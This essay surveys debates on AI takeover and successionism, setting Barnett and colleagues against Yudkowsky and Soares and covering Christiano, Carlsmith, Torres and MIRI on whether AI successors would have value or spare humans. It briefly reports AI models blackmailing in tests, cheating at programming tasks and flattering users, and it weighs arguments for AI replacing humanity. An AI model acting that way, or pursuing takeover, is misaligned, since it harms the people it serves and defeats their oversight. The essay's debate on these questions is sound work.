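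Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. Natural selection can only adjust the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, which trains AIs through many small corrections, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think it is more like learning inside a human brain. They say you do get what you train for when, for example, somebody grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, since that person will very probably come to think so too.

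The evolutionary examples may be more predictable than the book suggests. Falk Lieder, a commenter on Hanson's essay, argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things like calories, and a new food can set off the same detector. If people can predict such misfires, they may be able to prevent them in AIs. Erich Grunewald replied that this explanation works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. He thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least until their abilities went far beyond human level.

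Yudkowsky and Soares cite real AI behaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating at programming tasks, flattery, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say this behaviour seems to come from alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is distinctly human, and they seem to be right. That is not very reassuring, since a superintelligence with human vices could be a tyrant. But an AI with recognisably human vices may have absorbed some human virtues too, so the future it created might not be empty.

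Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to imitate people will behave like people whatever it wants. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies is plotting to poison the office. But we trust the coworker largely because we know far more about people than we do about AIs. Barnett and colleagues' stronger objection is that the theory can't be falsified. If no behaviour from a weaker AI could ever count against it, then bad behaviour from such an AI can't count in its favour either.

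As evidence, Barnett and colleagues say that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They add that AIs became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released its models, watched for problems and patched them in later versions.

How far this evidence applies to a superintelligence depends on how gradually AIs become powerful. Barnett and colleagues expect a middle period in which AIs, like Microsoft now, are hard to control but could not easily take over the world, so people can keep finding and correcting faults. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive test to come when an AI could win a conflict with humanity, and nobody can run that test on a weaker model. Everyday use also mostly shows whether a model refrains from doing harm, and an AI that is harmless in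 every conversation could still have no wish to fill a galaxy with happy minds.

The 2025 essay on doom tries to estimate the probability that AI successors would have values worth caring about. It gives an 80 per cent chance that they will be conscious, 90 per cent that there will be many of them, 99 per cent that they will care about each other, 90 per cent that they will get bored, 90 per cent that they will go on learning, and 80 per cent that they will avoid wireheading, which means seizing control of one's own reward signal instead of doing anything worthwhile. The product is 46 per cent, which the essay lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete.

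It then multiplies the chances of lacking each trait, and puts the chance of the classic paperclip future, in which all six are missing, at about four in ten million. If Yudkowsky is right that losing one essential value can be enough, the relevant figure is the chance of losing at least one, which is 54 per cent on the same estimates. Readers also objected that the chances should not simply be multiplied, because the traits are not independent.

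### Whether the case for delay is speciesist

Barnett makes a separate accusation against people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. As he describes it, their usual argument is that a catastrophe that ended civilization would destroy almost all future value, while a delay of some years would lose very little, so slowing AI down is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Barnett thinks this works for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind, but that AIs that replaced humanity could go on to build a civilization across many galaxies. He argues that treating the two as equal losses assumes the human species has special importance. He invites readers to replace "human values" with "North American values" and see whether the argument still sounds impartial.

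He accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people who died, and that an impartial case for delay is possible if AIs would not be conscious or would pursue worse goals. But he says hardly anyone makes that case in detail. Until somebody does, he thinks the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilization might be better or worse than ours.

The charge may be fair as an observation about the movement, and one commenter readily admitted to valuing human civilization over an AI civilization that had killed everyone. But it does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who supply the step that Barnett finds missing. They argue that most goals an AI might end up with would produce almost nothing of value for anyone, so the uncertainty is not symmetrical. Barnett can answer that training on human writing makes worthwhile goals much more likely, but then the disagreement is about AI, not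 species. The North American test doesn't count against them either, because opposition to torture is not parochial just because North Americans share it.

The 2025 essay guesses that a recognisable successor species would achieve about 70 per cent of the value that humans could. If there is a one in three chance of such successors and the alternatives are worth nothing, an AI takeover preserves about 23 per cent of the value on average. That is far better than extinction by asteroid, but more than three-quarters of the value is still lost. Anyone who accepted these numbers would have an impartial reason to want a delay, but would have to weigh it against the harm of waiting to people now alive, such as medical treatments arriving too late for them.

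### Other people's values

The argument that value is fragile may also count against the values of many humans, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He gives the argument in a general form. A goal and a slightly altered version of it rank ordinary options in mostly the same way, but their rankings may no longer be correlated in the extreme cases that a very powerful optimizer finds. The option that scores highest on the altered goal is then no better, by the standard of the original, than a random arrangement of matter.

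This argument also applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky counts as ruin, or with a happy life inside a simulation, which he also rejects. Given unlimited power, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, so each would want the galaxies for their own.

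Carlsmith extends the argument that value is fragile until nobody can trust even their own future self, who might change slightly after reading a book. He says this isn't Yudkowsky's view. He also thinks many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, which suggests to him that hasty appeals to fragility may be misleading about some AIs too. Grace notes that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences are unusual. Each removes something like boredom or consciousness entirely, whereas most disagreements between people are about how much weight to give things both sides value.

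In older work, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" rather than on any one person's present values. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, where those wishes agree. He also argued in 2008 that members of a sexually reproducing species must share their complex mental machinery, so humans differ in detail but not in basic design. An AI does not share that machinery, even if it was trained on everything people have written.

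This answer works only if people would agree, on reflection, far more than they do now. Carlsmith calls that a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with complete control, and that people live together now partly because nobody has that control. He admits that dividing power among many AIs would not be enough if they all wanted something like staples or thumbtacks.

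Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires value to be fragile enough that AIs trained on human writing would miss it, but robust enough that humans would not, despite their disagreements. Both can be true, because people have far more in common than the writing they share. But nobody has shown how much of what they have in common would remain if people had the power to pursue their values to the limit.

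## What the view says about humans alive today and about later successors

An AI that cared nothing for art or friendship might still leave people alone, because sparing them would take almost none of its resources. Paul Christiano made this argument in an exchange with Soares in the comments on Soares's 2023 essay. He agreed that AIs won't have cosmopolitan values by default, and that this makes handing the universe to AI a serious decision. But he thought Soares and Yudkowsky kept confusing that point with the claim that AIs will care so little about humans that they will use them for their atoms.

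### Whether an AI would spare the people it found here

Christiano used "kindness" to mean a slight concern that weak beings who already exist should get what they want. Soares renamed it "pseudokindness" because the ordinary word has too many other associations. Christiano estimated that humans would devote well over a millionth of their resources to the preferences of whatever weak creatures exist. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He found their confidence striking because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are by his estimate at least a million times kinder than that.

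Part of his reasoning is statistical. A mind whose messy preferences have many loosely related parts has many chances for one part to be kind. As an invented example, suppose a mind has a million independent drives, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. If either all the drives are kind or none are, the chance is one in a million. Training would also do little to remove such slight kindness, because the trait would hardly hinder the AI.

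According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky thought human kindness came from about ten accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict other people. Aliens probably wouldn't share these accidents, and AIs almost certainly wouldn't. Christiano argued instead that if ten unrelated things made humans kinder, other minds will probably have some of their own, and that developers already train AIs to imitate people and to seem kind. He found it a compelling counterargument that evolution shaped humans while they were dumb, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smart, which could eventually remove its kindness. But he thought this would only happen if kindness were a real disadvantage in training.

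Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50 per cent, partly because of war and rapid industrialization. He thought people should strongly avoid a takeover in any case.

Yudkowsky agrees that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. In 2023, a listener of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, asked him why an AI couldn't just fly off and ignore the Earth. In the *Transcript*, he accepts that the AI would only need to care about us "by a very tiny fraction". But he says that getting it to care a little is the same problem as getting it to care completely, just as somebody has to write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that runs it only occasionally.

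In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sunlight it could collect if it left a gap for the Earth. He compares this to the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, $77.18, which Arnault will not send you just because you ask. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that wealth by itself makes people generous. But most people who would refuse to give a stranger $77 would also refuse to kill the stranger for $77, and Christiano has the second refusal in mind.

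In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that horses are still around after losing most of their economic use because some humans like them. An AI would spare humans too if it enjoyed having them around more than whatever it could build out of their bodies, but he doesn't think anybody knows how to make such an AI.

In his reply to Christiano, Soares argued that there are many ways to care slightly about people and that most of them would turn out badly. If an AI granted everyone's wishes, for example, only the most careful people would survive and be well. If it wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. He also doubted that humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if he could instead spend the money on helping them develop and learn the meaning of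 friendship.

Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count almost every life form as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might edit the humans it kept, much as human conservationists might edit out mosquitoes that kill children. They offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts, since they don't expect AIs to get even this close.

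Christiano asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that can talk and is wondering whether the approaching humans will murder them all. He thought most people who wanted to help such creatures would ask them about a plan, notice that they disliked it, and try something else. That requires some respect for their autonomy but not a complete theory of what is good for them. Another commenter added that anyone afraid of ruining aliens with gifts can leave them alone.

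This seems right about murder, and it is a problem for the comparison with Windows. Giving people a wonderful future may well need the whole program, but leaving them alone is more like not deleting somebody else's files. Soares has a better case about slower damage. He pictured creatures with somewhat inconsistent preferences, who agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The exchange shifted him a little towards thinking that an AI might keep people and warp them rather than kill them. He thought the argument for this justified a probability of at least one in a thousand.

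Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that such kindness would survive reflection. He thought that after enough thought he would, more likely than not, stop favouring the people alive in 2022 over those who could be alive instead. An AI might keep caring about something human-like but prefer an idealised version to the people who exist. Christiano answered that this was a claim about what humans would come to want. He did not believe that humans, given time to think, would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures.

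Habryka's argument is awkward for cosmopolitans because concern for all minds may not protect the people already here. A mind that gave equal weight to every being that could exist might, out of concern for others, kill eight billion humans to make room for happier beings.

Another commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty, such as a taste for its enemies' suffering. The commenter would selfishly prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on whatever mixture of desires it had. Christiano agreed that what an AI wanted for humans might conflict with what they wanted for themselves, but he thought spite much less likely in AIs than in people, because an AI gains nothing from spite in training. The commenter suggested that it might gain something if developers trained AIs to compete with one another. Similarly, Yudkowsky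 and Soares say in a footnote that an AI would care about Hell as much as Heaven unless it were somehow biased towards the things people speak well of. Developers do reward AIs for seeming kind and not for seeming cruel, so kindness and cruelty are probably not equally likely, though nobody can say much about either at a trillionth part.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A miracle cure might save the friend but leave them paralysed from the neck down, but nobody would mention that in the warning. Christiano thinks that this much confidence makes people who warn about AI look unreasonable without adding much to their case, since a 50 per cent chance of killing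 everyone is practically as alarming as 95. He is probably right about most audiences. However, the commenter who worried about cruelty pointed out that some people might accept even odds of a long and happy life if the alternative was a pause so long that they died of old age.

We can't infer much about the wider future from this. Suppose an AI gave humans a billionth of what it controlled and handled it well. Everyone now alive might be better off, while the AI used the rest for other ends. If those ends were worthless, a cosmopolitan would have lost nearly everything, but someone who mainly wanted their children to live would have lost very little. In another footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a waste of a universe" for humanity to end up in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars. The opposite could also happen, if an AI killed everyone and then built something magnificent.

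### Preferring one's own kind

*Should The Future Be Human?* quotes an account in which Page called Musk a speciesist in 2015 and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Musk's answer does not depend on any forecast about AI.

A 2025 LessWrong essay against successionism defends an answer of this kind. Its author accepts that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but opposes replacement out of a preference for their own kind. They would not kill or sterilise family members to make way for smarter, kinder, happier people. The reader who described himself to Soares as a "human-centric carbon chauvinist" seems to have held a similar view. On this view, the successors' happiness hardly matters.

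However, the author would accept humanity gradually turning into something else, as long as each generation endorsed the next and nobody was replaced at any particular moment. The author contrasts our descent from apes with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. Even a very fast computer simulation of the author's family and all their descendants might be acceptable, if everyone in it really lived. Accepting that would mean being partial to a line of descent rather than to a species or to biology.

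One commenter replied that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt their opponents and rightly try to suppress it. This shows that biology alone doesn't justify a preference. But people can keep their love for their families without giving up much else they value, which isn't true of revenge. The commenter answered that a preference for humans does mean giving up something of value if it leaves no room for sentient AIs. This objection is harder to dismiss. Parents may spend their own money on their own children, but it doesn't follow that humanity may claim every galaxy. Another commenter proposed giving people with ordinary attachments everything within a billion light years and impartial people the rest.

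The argument from lost value gives no reason to object if the successors were conscious, happy and kind to one another, and humanity gave way without violence. Yudkowsky has more or less said so. According to Torres's article in Truthdig, he told Wolfram that he was not concerned about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the organism would not be better. Torres also quotes a later exchange with Daniel Faggella about superintelligences that still care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun. Yudkowsky said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way to get them, and a reliable one, he "would ultimately make that trade-off". He added that this is not the choice people face.

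This is compatible with his and Soares's condemnation of killing for a vision of the future if the wrong of killing is very serious but not unlimited, and people sometimes say odd things about extreme hypotheticals. Still, Yudkowsky does not guarantee that humanity comes first. The 2025 essay makes the same complaint about much of the AI safety community, which would welcome a suitably good AI in humanity's place.

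### Respect for others' lives and choices

Scott Alexander objects to violent replacement without relying on either partiality or a forecast. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want humans to fight back. He also says it would be a very strange use of the word "racist" to apply it to Native Americans for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the rights to life, liberty and property override questions about who is superior, and he would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace humans by force.

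The comparison is a good reply to Page, since few people think the colonists' better weapons gave them a right to the land. It isn't an objection to successors who arrive peacefully. And if AIs can have rights, humans could be the colonists in the comparison.

Carlsmith takes up both sides of this in *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after the AI that only wants paperclips. He points out that a classical utilitarian with enough power would also kill everyone, because human bodies are not the most efficient way to turn atoms into pleasure. So decent people must have some reason not to do such things beyond better taste in how to fill the universe. He thinks they respond directly to what others want, so if aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them. He would also help them on their own terms when doing so takes few resources, and would not enslave them.

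Carlsmith then separates the fear that AI will kill people and take what is theirs from the fear that its values will steer the future. Ordinary morality is very clear that killing and theft are wrong and that people may defend themselves, but less clear about a future shaped by somebody else's values. He imagines a group of friendly, law-abiding humans whose one quirk is that they spend their own money on paperclips and keep boxes of them in the garage. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. Carlsmith thinks a person who woke up in a peaceful alien civilization that made only paperclips, without any suffering, should mostly leave it alone too, even if they liked fun much more than paperclips.

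Carlsmith stresses that he does not expect misaligned AIs to be like the one in his example. The example also depends on the paperclips being in somebody's own garage. Nobody owns the distant galaxies, where most of the value that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to lose lies. Carlsmith admits that it is hard to say when something becomes someone's property. But his argument does restrict what humans may do to an AI that already exists, even one whose tastes they find pointless. It gives humans much less reason to build such an AI, as does Christiano's point about reversed roles.

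### The successors that MIRI would welcome

MIRI wants smarter-than-human systems to be built eventually, though it campaigns to stop their development now. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024), its communications manager, wrote that MIRI's objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. But a footnote says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that MIRI wants them "only once we know how to do so safely". In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hope that humans or their descendants will live alongside strange new civilizations. They would feel betrayed if people built machines that could think and dream, only to enslave them.

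Torres argues that this is itself a plan for replacing humanity. Torres uses "terminal extinction" for the end of our species and "final extinction" for its end without any posthuman descendants, and thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to the second. If so, our species would end whether or not anyone controlled the AI. Torres calls the plan to build a controlled AI "digital eugenics" and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding it from their readers.

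Torres's accusation of secrecy is weak, because Yudkowsky and Soares say openly in the supplement that humanity should build superintelligence someday. Torres also says they want it as quickly as possible, but they ask people to back off for the foreseeable future. The charge about replacement is more serious. In an interview that Torres quotes, Yudkowsky imagines a happy future of "beings of light" living in computers powered by the Sun. He suggests that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park.

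Torres takes this to mean that humans would disappear. But in the same passage Yudkowsky sees a case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. On that reading, everybody now alive could live as long as they liked, and the species might still end because nobody had ordinary human children any more. This would be terminal extinction, though nobody would be killed. Torres is right that the result for the species is the same as if an AI burned everyone for fuel, but the two outcomes are completely different to somebody who cares about the people they know.

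Consent is harder to judge when children are involved. Yudkowsky wonders whether it is ethical to have a human child when a transhuman one is possible, and compares the human child to a "crippled" one. Torres finds this language deeply offensive. In the words Torres quotes, Yudkowsky does not say whether he would forbid such births or only disapprove of them, which would matter greatly to parents who wanted an ordinary child. Nobody can ask the children, but that is true of every child. The sacrifice Yudkowsky discussed with Faggella would plainly fail any test of consent.

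It is also unclear who would decide that the time had come. Yudkowsky and Soares write about what "humanity" should build, and about planting seeds and then stepping back, but they don't describe a vote or treaty that would authorise it. A superintelligence that followed humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, as Yudkowsky once proposed, might overrule what people want now. One reader of the 2025 essay thought most humans, after reflection, might see deliberately creating an unenhanced human as child abuse. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI asks governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", the controls needed to halt dangerous AI development, but it doesn't ask company leaders to declare whether they want AI to replace humanity. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would also mean deciding for people not yet born.
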